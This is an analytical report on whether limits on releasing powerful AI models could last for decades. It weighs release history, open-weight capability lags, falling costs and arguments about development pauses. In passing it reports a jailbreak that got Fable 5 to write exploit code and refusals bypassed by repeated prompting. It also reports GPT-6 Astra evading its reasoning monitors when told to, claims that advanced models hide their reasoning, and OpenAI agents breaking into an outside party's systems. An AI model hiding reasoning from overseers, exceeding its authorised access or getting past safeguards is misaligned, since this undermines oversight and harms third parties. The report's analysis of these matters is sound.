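# Would limits on releasing powerful AI last for decades? The arguments, and how long-range technology forecasts can be tested

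## What is restricted, and how long release limits have lasted so far

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) limit some of their best models to a small group of approved users and release others with some abilities blocked, usually because the models could otherwise help someone break into computer systems or make a biological weapon. These limits are capability-based restrictions, which means they depend on what a model can do rather than who built it or how a customer uses it. The US government and two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, imposed several between April and September 2026. People disagree about whether such limits will last for months, years or decades.

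A model's behavior depends on its parameters, or weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. The most capable models at a given time are called the frontier. Most frontier models are closed, meaning that the company keeps the weights on servers it controls and customers send requests over the internet. The company can filter and log those requests, turn customers away, or switch the model off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, then run and alter them on their own computers, and nobody can recall the downloaded copies. A release limit therefore requires closed weights, and it keeps a capability out of reach only until some open-weight model has the same capability.

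Companies decide when to restrict a model partly by capability thresholds, which they write into their own safety policies. A threshold describes an ability and commits the company to certain protections once a model has it. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a level called "High" and above it one called "Critical". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for a Critical rating in cybersecurity, either of which is enough:

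- The model can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them, with no human help.
- Given only a broad goal, the model can devise a new kind of attack on a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish.

Neither condition has a time limit. A company can release a model over the threshold once it judges the model's protections good enough, so how long the restriction lasts depends on how fast safeguards improve and who judges them.

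### Three things that might last

A forecast that "the restriction" will last for decades could refer to a fixed limit, a moving limit or a ban on development.

A fixed limit keeps one level of capability from the public, such as the skill at attacking software that Anthropic's best model had in April 2026. It ends once the public can get that level of skill from anyone. A moving limit covers the newest or strongest models and stops covering older ones as the frontier advances. A ban on development stops companies from training models beyond some point, so there is no such model to withhold.

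Suppose a law reserves every new frontier model for vetted organizations during its first six months, and a stronger model appears every six months. After twenty years the law has covered forty models, each of which reached the public six months after it was finished. Yet on every day of those twenty years, the strongest model was off limits to the public. The limit has therefore lasted six months if we measure the public's wait for a given capability, and twenty years so far if we measure how long the restriction has been in force.

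Which evidence counts depends on whether a limit is fixed or moving. If open-weight developers copy a withheld capability within a year, a fixed limit on that capability has ended, but a moving limit has already shifted to something newer. If a rule allows a model's release only once a stronger model replaces it, a halt in progress would turn that moving limit into a fixed one.

The US government's access framework could become a moving limit. In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to set up a framework under which AI companies could voluntarily give the government access to powerful new models for up to 30 days before broader release (Fortune, 2026). If the framework became permanent and every company joined, each new model would be held back for up to 30 days, indefinitely into the future.

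### The record from 2019 to 2026

The obvious place to start on duration is the base rate, which means how often an outcome occurred in past cases judged to be similar. The cases so far are few:

| Restriction | How long | What opened | What stayed closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | February to 5 November 2019, about nine months | All four sizes of the model, weights included | Nothing |
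| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | From 7 April 2026; 63 days until the public got a model of the same class | Most of its abilities, through Claude Fable 5 | Its hacking and advanced biology skills |
| Blocked answers in Claude Fable 5 | From 9 June 2026; some blocks eased after 59 days, others after 84 | Everyday biology and medicine; finding software flaws | Building attacks on those flaws; professional biology research |
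| US export-control directive | 12 to 30 June 2026, 18 days; access returned on 1 July | Fable 5, worldwide | The blocks Fable 5 already had, now slightly wider |
| Limited preview of GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | From late June 2026; OpenAI planned on weeks | General release, under OpenAI's plan | Dangerous biology, chemistry and cyber answers |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 7 August to 3 September 2026, 27 days from first warning to release | The model, with defensive security work | Building attacks, except for selected testers |

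The limit on GPT-2, a text generator, is the only one on the list that ended completely. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to mass-produce propaganda and spam, so it released the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, in February 2019 and a medium one in May. It released a version with 774 million parameters in August. By then, OpenAI wrote, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, while the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version several times larger than any OpenAI was withholding. OpenAI released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 5 November, the same day The Next Web published *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

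Two findings made that last step easier. In a Cornell University survey, readers gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, which suggested that the full model added little danger. OpenAI had also seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The company acknowledged that others had released larger language models since August, and that it was finishing its schedule mainly to give the field an example of staged release. The limit therefore held back very little in its last couple of months. GPT-2 is still a weak guide to the later cases, because releasing a propaganda generator risks much less harm than releasing a tool for attacking hospitals.

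The restrictions of 2026 began with concerns about hacking. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human researchers. It offered the model only through a program called Project Glasswing, which came with up to $100 million in usage credits, Quartz (2026) reported. Roughly 50 organizations had access at first, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon's cloud business. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* reports that Mythos turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks, compared with two for Anthropic's previous flagship model. The same essay criticized Anthropic for publishing the model's successes without its rate of false alarms, which left outsiders unable to check whether the decision was sound. Some analysts dismissed the limited release as marketing,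 according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*.

The aim was to let defenders repair their systems first. Anthropic said from the start that it hoped to give everyone models of this class once it had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. By early June it was adding about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public, under three months after it had called all existing safeguards insufficient, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

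This was possible because Anthropic changed what it restricted, from who could use the model in April to what most people could ask of it in June. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which went only to vetted partners, but smaller AI systems called classifiers check every exchange with Fable. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or suspected distillation (training a rival model on another model's answers), an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions set off a classifier.

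*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately made its initial restrictions too broad, blocking almost all biology questions, because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. On 7 August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier, which cut diverted biology questions by about 85%, though virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked. The next version, Fable 5.1, became generally available on 1 September, according to mythos.one's unofficial guide, *How to Use Claude Mythos*. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says the public can use the model to search for software flaws but not to develop attacks on them, and that questions about life-science research still go to a weaker model.

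Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November and blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, according to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), which also reports Anthropic's claim that its protection was as strong as before. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) keeps the two products separate, offering Fable to everyone and Mythos to organizations that apply and pass a check.

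How long Anthropic's restriction lasted depends on the capability. The public waited about two months for a model of the Mythos class, and nearly five months for permission to use one to look for software flaws. In September, the public still could not use one to build attacks or do professional biology. With each new model, Anthropic has continued to give vetted users a fuller version and everyone else a filtered one, and it has not announced an end to this arrangement. The arrangement is already close to a moving limit, although nobody has declared one.

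### The June directive and the government's role

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government sent Anthropic an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export controls are rules on what may leave a country or reach foreigners. The directive applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all customers.

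The US government ordered the suspension because of a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic complied, but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other public models could do the same, and that applying such a standard to everyone would halt nearly all frontier releases. The company did not dispute that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set down in law, with clear technical grounds.

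The company later ran the comparison and reported that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one demonstration attack in Amazon's report. The company has an interest in this result. If the result is right, the directive withheld nothing that a determined attacker didn't already have, and the case is weak evidence of how long governments would hold back a capability that was actually new.

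The government withdrew the directive in stages. On 26 June it approved Mythos 5 for a first set of US users, which *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes what the company did at the same time, possibly in exchange. Anthropic trained a new classifier that stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts more harmless programming work. It promised the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power to help officials test them.

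This restriction ended after 18 days because of negotiation, not because a rival caught up or a deadline expired. But the legal tool used to impose it remains, and Bove noted the risk that the government could turn Anthropic's models off again whenever it saw fit.

In late June, OpenAI finished GPT-5.6, a family of three models. At the same government's request, it began with a preview for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that even the versions with safeguards went only to organizations the government had approved. OpenAI planned to make the models generally available within weeks and said this kind of government access process should not become the "long-term default". It called the limited preview voluntary, but refusing would have been obviously risky because Anthropic's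 models were still switched off by order at the time.

### A model rated "Critical" goes on sale

If capability thresholds were going to produce long restrictions, GPT-6 Astra was the model most likely to face one. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in the model. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold. In expert-led tests, Astra had broken out of a hardened web browser and run commands on the underlying computer, starting from only an opened file. OpenAI released the model on 3 September.

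OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse harmful requests. In tests with cyber jailbreaks it refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model of the previous family. To catch what the model misses, separate classifiers check conversations, and accounts that look risky face stricter refusals. Whenever Astra uses tools, another monitor checks its reasoning and actions and can stop a task that seems unauthorized. The company also tightened security around the model's files, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Ordinary users can have Astra review code for security holes but not create attacks, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI first opened the more advanced work to a small group of testers, with a wider program for defenders, Daybreak Blue, to follow.

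A Critical rating therefore delayed public access by several weeks and blocked one category of use. The same episode includes the closest thing on record to a halt in development. OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks after some of its AI agents broke into an outside party's systems during a cybersecurity test, in what became known as the Hugging Face incident. It held some larger training runs back for longer and restarted the biggest on 28 August.

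Companies and governments opened access to the withheld models in these cases in well under a year, but the cases are a weak base rate. Five of the six involve two companies and one government in a single half-year, so they are hardly independent. Except in the case of GPT-2, only the blanket refusal ended, and the narrower blocks mostly remained. The oldest restriction of 2026 began in April and was only eight months old at the start of December, too recent to show whether it will last a decade. The record is therefore some evidence against whole models staying locked away for years, but little evidence of how long the remaining blocks will last.

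### Models that staff doubt can ever be released

The next restrictions may not follow the same pattern. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 24 November 2026, draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. It reports that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. An intermediate proposal is to keep future frontier models for internal use and perhaps sell products built on them.

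OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. As an example, the spokesperson cited a recent model whose initial training Anthropic had delayed for security reasons. In the replies Mills reports, neither spokesperson denied that there was a debate.

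The sources are anonymous, and two dozen people chosen by a reporter are not a representative sample of opinion at either company. They say that the most advanced models hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them, and OpenAI's published results partly support this. Its safety overview for Astra reports that the model is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its visible reasoning, and that it sometimes succeeded when testers instructed it to evade the monitors. But in separate alignment evaluations, OpenAI found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules. The published results therefore support the worry about monitoring more than the conclusion that such models can never be released.

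This fear differs from the one behind the spring restrictions. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of what customers might do with it, and filtering their requests was a workable answer. Such a filter does much less about a model that acts against its developer's wishes. A release limit does little either, because the developer still runs the model, which is Anthropic's point in its reply. People who take this danger seriously therefore have reason to favor limits on training or internal use, which moves them from a fixed or moving limit toward a ban on development.

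### How long people expect the limits to last

In a Guardian essay excerpted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier expects rivals and open models to catch up so soon that any ban delays the problem only "for a short while". The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) likewise says access limits help only in the immediate short term, and favors putting the effort into repairing vulnerable systems instead. A security executive quoted by Nolan in April said Mythos-level hacking would be widely available in six to 18 months, and attributed the estimate to Anthropic's own people. OpenAI regards government-approved previews as a temporary step toward broad release. Anthropic ties the duration of its limits to its safeguards, narrowing each block as its classifiers improve and serving vetted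 users in the meantime. Some employees of both companies think certain models should never be released. A forecast that limits will last for decades depends largely on governments keeping a moving limit or a ban on development in force wherever anyone could train such a model.

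## How quickly a restricted capability becomes available elsewhere

A fixed limit can lose its effect without anyone lifting it, because other developers catch up. The first to do so is usually a rival company. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, in April 2026. Anthropic restricted its model to selected partners. OpenAI was selling access to GPT-5.5 by 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, according to release dates from the research organization Epoch AI.

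Once a developer publishes the weights of a model about as good as the restricted one, no filter or account check applies to the downloaded copies. Anyone with the weights can also often reverse the training that taught the model to refuse. When the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks, AISI's testers got past the refusals without reversing that training, by repeating the request a few times.

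At this point the capability is available, but it may still be expensive to use. A hard task can take a model hours on costly chips, so at first only well-funded groups can afford it. As chips and software improve, the cost of the same work falls until a small criminal group can afford it too.

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger one's answers, can speed the spread of a restricted capability. The stronger model's owner has already paid to work out how to solve the problems, so the copier pays mostly for the answers. Limiting a release hinders distillation because developers without access to the model can't collect its answers. But people can get around the limits. Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, points out that members of an online chat group got into Mythos while Anthropic was limiting it most tightly.

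Developers and commentators disagree about how much open-weight models owe to distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of distilling its models and urged US policymakers to act. Lambert, who supports open models, calls this regulatory capture, the use of regulation to hold back competitors, and complains that Anthropic has shared little technical evidence. An earlier piece in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, accepts that distillation helps open models keep up on major tests, though not necessarily by much. Another Interconnects piece, *GLM-5.3*, credits the strong results of a fairly small model from the Chinese company Z.ai mainly to the company's skill and long experience. If Lambert is right, withholding a model from the public slows copiers only a little, but if distillation matters a lot, tighter release limits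 would delay copiers for longer than the current figures suggest.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers measure the capability lag by giving open-weight and closed models the same tests, called benchmarks, and finding how long ago the best closed model reached the best open-weight model's current score. Epoch AI uses its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of that index for hacking, and AISI runs its own hacking tests. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Another analysis covered 17 benchmarks and separated public ones, whose questions anyone can look up, from private ones.

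| Source | Ability tested | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| 17-benchmark analysis | General, public benchmarks | 2026 | 4–6 months |
| 17-benchmark analysis | General, private benchmarks | 2026 | 8–10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | Most of 2025 | 6–10 months |
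| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | General | 4 November 2026 | 64 days |

Epoch's two figures for 2026, four months and six months, differ in how they treat close scores. For every day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. Index scores carry some error, so Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results (bootstrapping). It counted the open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. By this test, an open-weight model might plausibly have caught up after an average of four months. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average rose to six months. Someone planning defenses should probably use the shorter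 figure, but a claim that a limit has already ended should rest on the longer one.

Raschka's much shorter figure is the lag for one model on the day its weights were released. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after the release of Claude Fable 5.1, the first public model to reach the same score. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out. Epoch's daily average includes these waits between releases, while a release-day figure measures the lag at its lowest. Other models in Raschka's data were further behind at release: 95 days for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, and 175 for Amazon Ergo, a US model whose weights came out on 1 December.

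The longest lag in the table comes from private benchmarks. The analysts set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model to cross each one and the first open-weight model to do so. Epoch also reports that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more to the public ones. Hosting problems may explain part of the difference, because testers often run Chinese models through outside companies to keep private questions secret, and a faulty setup there can lower the score. If tuning explains most of the difference, public benchmarks understate the lag on real work by several months.

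AISI's range of four to seven months comes from two kinds of hacking test. In the first, AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as taking a program apart to see how it works, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In the second, AISI placed models in a simulated company network of about 20 computers, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. Long attacks require planning as well as hacking skill, which could explain the larger gap. AISI has fewer of these networks than short tasks, so it considers the network results weaker evidence.

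The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, ran its own tests of GLM-5.2 and found that it matched Opus 4.6 at hacking but overall matched only GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The lag on a dangerous skill can therefore be shorter than the general lag, which matters because companies restrict particular skills. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 was still worse at hacking than closed models already on public sale, such as Claude Opus 4.8.

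The studies disagree on whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch's average rose slightly between its two reports, and the lag has grown since January 2025 in the 17-benchmark analysis, but AISI saw it shrink.

All of these figures are probably too low, because companies have their best models for some time before anyone outside can test them. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and withholds it until July, and an open-weight developer matches it in September. A study that measures from public release would record a lag of two months, although the true lag was eight. A release limit can therefore shorten the measured lag without helping open-weight developers. Both Epoch and Raschka acknowledge that unreleased models could be further ahead. The Interconnects piece on Mythos estimates a delay of 6 to 18 months from the time a capability exists inside a closed lab. If Anthropic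 and OpenAI have unreleased models far stronger than anything on sale, as some of their employees told Axios, the true lag may already be well above the measured one.

### Has an open-weight model matched Mythos?

In July 2026 an open-weight equivalent of Mythos still looked some way off. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build a complete attack from a given software flaw. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

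Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, closed most of that gap in a few months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compared the two models on new simulated networks with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the full attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two of ten. On a harder version of the network, Kimi succeeded once, while Mythos 5 came close but didn't finish. AISI called Kimi the first open-weight model to reach this level.

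Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, and Kimi's weights came out just under five months later, on 4 November. Anthropic had withheld an earlier version, Mythos Preview, in April. If Mythos 5 is at least as good as the Preview, open-weight developers matched the Preview within seven months of its announcement. That is near the early end of the six to 18 months that a security executive predicted in April.

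The match is incomplete. The difference between three successes and two, in ten attempts each, is too small to be meaningful, and AISI's networks have no human defenders. Much of the alarm about Mythos was about its ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software such as web browsers. Breaking into a simulated network only partly tests that ability.

The frontier had also advanced by then. Neither model could break into AISI's hardest network, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra already had. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027. On the day AISI published its comparison, Anthropic announced a new ban, applying to all customers, on using Claude to work on breaking encryption. A limit fixed at the hacking skill of April 2026 would therefore have lasted about seven months, while the companies'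 actual restrictions had shifted to newer abilities.

### When the capability becomes affordable

Even free weights can be expensive to run. Suppose a task costs C today, the people a limit is supposed to keep out can spend B, and the cost of the task falls by a factor of g each year. After t years the task costs C/g^t. Setting that equal to B and solving for the time gives

**T = ln(C/B) / ln(g)**

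where ln is the natural logarithm and T is the number of years until those people can afford the task.

Epoch AI estimates that g is about 13. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) based this estimate on the lowest cost of reaching a given score at different dates on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. For example, scoring 75% on a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

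If the cost of a task falls 13-fold each year (g = 13), a task that costs $100,000 today will cost $1,000 after ln(100)/ln(13) = 4.61/2.56 = 1.8 years. A 10,000-fold fall, from $100,000 to $10, takes 3.6 years.

By the same formula, a 10,000-fold gap lasts 30 years only if g is no higher than 10,000^(1/30), or about 1.36. Costs could then fall by at most 26% a year, whereas Epoch's figure means they fall by 92%.

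Other researchers find slower declines. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected more than 21,000 posted prices from 86 providers and adjusted them for model quality. The adjusted prices fell about 2.1-fold a year (0.73 log points).

| Estimate | g | Time to close a 100-fold gap | Time to close a 10,000-fold gap |
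|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, average | 13 | 1.8 years | 3.6 years |
| *The Price of Progress* | 5 to 10 | 2.0 to 2.9 years | 4.0 to 5.7 years |
| Roodman and Bye, two years after a score is first reached | 4.7 | 3.0 years | 6.0 years |
| Zhu | 2.1 | 6.3 years | 12.6 years |

Zhu also reports that the price per completed task stopped falling, because newer models that reason at length use more text per task, which cancelled out the lower price of text. If the price stays flat (g = 1), the gap would never close. But an attacker who wants one particular skill can pick the cheapest model that does the job, and Roodman and Bye track that lowest price. Their figure is probably closer to what the attacker would pay than an index of posted prices across the whole market.

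None of Roodman and Bye's five benchmarks involves hacking, but AISI's July tests allow a rough check of whether its cost falls as quickly. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost 28 cents. The first pair implies a fall of about 15-fold a year, and the second implies a much faster one. Two pairs of models are weak evidence, but they don't suggest that hacking gets cheaper more slowly than other work.

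The formula doesn't cover the cost of training a model, because the 13-fold figure is for running one to reach a given benchmark score. The figure also includes closed models, so people who can only use open-weight models may have to wait longer, by roughly the capability lag.

The other limit is that g isn't constant. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a given score falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, perhaps because companies briefly charge extra for a new ability. If the rate slows steadily over those two years and then stays constant, a 100-fold gap closes after 1.4 years and a 10,000-fold gap after 4.2 years. If it keeps slowing, a large gap could last much longer. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), measures the decline since 2023, so applying it to the next 30 years means extrapolating from about three years of data.

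The same formula can be used to test the claim that an 11-fold rise in hardware prices would add about a decade to the wait. Such a rise multiplies C by at most 11, so it adds at most ln(11)/ln(g) years. With g = 13, that is 0.93 years, or about 11 months. For the added wait to reach a decade, g would have to be 1.27, which is lower than any estimate in the table. If g stayed at 13, prices would have to rise nearly 140 billion-fold.

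The claim probably fails even if software stops improving and only hardware gets cheaper. Roodman and Bye write that the cost of AI has fallen six times faster than the cost of computing. If they are comparing logarithmic rates, computing gets cheaper by a factor of about 1.5 a year, and the 11-fold price rise would cause a delay of between five and six years. Expensive hardware could cause a longer delay by slowing the research that makes models cheaper, which would lower g. Most of that delay would come from the slower research, not directly from the price rise.

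### Costly hardware, fewer open releases and removed skills

The largest models need far more hardware than most people own, so far fewer people can afford to run one than can download it. In April, Interconnects guessed that a model the size of Mythos might need on the order of 100 Nvidia H100 chips, at about $10,000 a day, and might still run slowly.

Kimi K3.1 Pro has weakened this objection. Its maker calls it a "3T-class" model, meaning it has about three trillion parameters, whereas Interconnects had assumed eight trillion for Mythos. AISI put the cost of each successful attack with Kimi at about $42. Attackers who rent a model pay only for the time they use, and the hosting company spreads the cost of the chips over many customers. Attackers who don't trust a hosting company would still have to pay for their own chips, but that cost falls as smaller models improve. Epoch AI's *Open-weight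 models* notes that in August 2025, models that fit on consumer graphics cards were matching frontier performance within a year or less. The hardware objection therefore supports a delay of perhaps another year or two for the poorest attackers, and much less for an organized group.

A more serious possibility is that developers stop publishing weights. In July, Lambert expected that within six months the US government would ban or indefinitely delay open-weight models clearly stronger than GPT-5.5 or GLM-5.2. So far the White House's voluntary framework leaves out open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Lambert argued that a ban in the United States alone would do little, since criminals could download the models from elsewhere, and that only a global agreement could limit how capable open models become.

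Developers may also stop publishing weights for commercial reasons. Alibaba publishes the weights of some Qwen models but, according to Epoch's list, sells its larger Qwen3-Max only as a service. Interconnects predicted in April that the best open-weight models would soon fall further behind in general ability, though perhaps not in narrow areas such as programming. However, Amazon Ergo is a strong open-weight model from a US company, so the supply no longer depends only on China. If every leading developer stopped, the lag studies would be useless as a guide, because they all assume that someone keeps publishing.

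Developers can also reduce a dangerous skill before they publish a model. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working attacks and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. The reduction was modest, with the score on one hacking test falling from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's October report on the release. The previous model had scored 33%. AISI then found that the published model refused none of AISI's hacking tasks and performed about as well as Mythos 5.

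This attempt did not keep the capability from the public. A developer might do better, but it would have to limit more than the model's hacking skills. Interconnects suggests that a model can probably learn most of those skills just by becoming extremely good at programming, which is what customers pay for. Someone with the model's weights could also try to retrain it to hack.

### Whether defenders use the time

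A fixed limit can also lose its purpose because the capability becomes less dangerous. Releasing a model does less harm if software companies have repaired the flaws it can find before attackers get a similar model. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed systems. Anthropic's partners have had that access since April, about seven months before Kimi's weights came out.

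Some evidence suggests that defenders used the time. In October 2026 companies disclosed so many critical flaws that people began to call the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thinks repair work has probably sped up behind the scenes, with more people and money going into it, and takes reports of overstretched security teams as a sign that the system is working. But Lambert also sees that month as the point when AI's cyber risks began to materialize. A surge in known flaws fits both readings, since attackers can exploit a flaw until somebody fixes it.

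Actual harm is the better measure, and the early data on it were reassuring. In the 8 October edition of *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) cited Epoch data showing that cyber incidents had stayed flat since Fable 5 was released in June. Those data were collected before Black October and before Kimi K3.1 Pro was released, so they don't measure how well defenders cope once attackers have a similar model.

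Fixing a flaw can temporarily help attackers, because software makers sometimes publish the code for a fix before users receive the update, and the code reveals where the flaw is. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim. GLM-5.3 did this despite being six to seven months behind the frontier on hacking. At Epoch's rate of decline, the same attack would cost about $77 a year later. A lead therefore does little for defenders unless updates reach users quickly.

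Open-weight models can help defenders too. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. The network company Cisco has released open-weight models that search code for flaws. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls this overstated because hospitals can't adapt as quickly as ransomware gangs, which can change their tactics in a week.

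How useful the lag is depends on what needs repairing. A browser maker can send out an update within days or weeks, but replacing a widely used form of encryption takes years, which may be why the US National Security Agency reportedly pressed AI companies to curb research on breaking it. There is no equivalent of a software update for biological weapons, so preparing for them means slower work such as developing vaccines and monitoring for outbreaks. AISI warns that its lag figures apply only to hacking. One warning sign in biology is CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive questions than the US models it was compared with.

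## What could keep a restriction in force for decades

A restriction can last for decades only if it can be enforced and politicians continue to support it. An open-weight model matched Mythos at hacking within about seven months, so a limit on that level of skill could have lasted that long only if governments had stopped developers everywhere from publishing such a model. A limit that moves as AI advances is easier to keep, but successive governments still have to renew it.

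### From a temporary pause to a police state

In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their largest models. The AI forecaster Matthew Barnett replied by arguing against any pause without an end date. Barnett saw a 10% to 50% chance that governments would place open-ended legal limits on developing advanced AI and that these limits would delay its spread by more than ten years, compared with no regulation. "Advanced AI" here means AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 an hour.

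The forecast is about a ban on development, or rules that amount to one, so a moving limit on releases would not count. Barnett described three ways such a ban could come about:

- Legislators write an open-ended ban, as many countries have done for human cloning.
- A government extends a pause that it meant to be temporary. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a plan to close all its reactors.
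- Regulators set requirements so strict that almost nobody can meet them. It is legal to build a nuclear plant in the United States, but the country's nuclear capacity has barely changed since 1990.

Barnett thought governments would extend an AI pause by default. They would want evidence of safety before lifting it, and developers might be unable to supply it for decades, because the AI people fear most would hide its intentions even from close inspection. Chips would also pile up during the pause, and developers could use them all at once when it ended, so AI might improve very suddenly. Ending the pause would therefore seem more dangerous the longer it lasted. People who wanted a ban for other reasons, such as protecting their jobs, would help to defend the pause.

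The better-known part of the argument concerns what it would take to hold a ban once it existed:

1. A country that ignored the ban could become enormously rich, perhaps richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. Governments already fail to get rid of tax havens, and a tax haven gains much less by breaking ranks.
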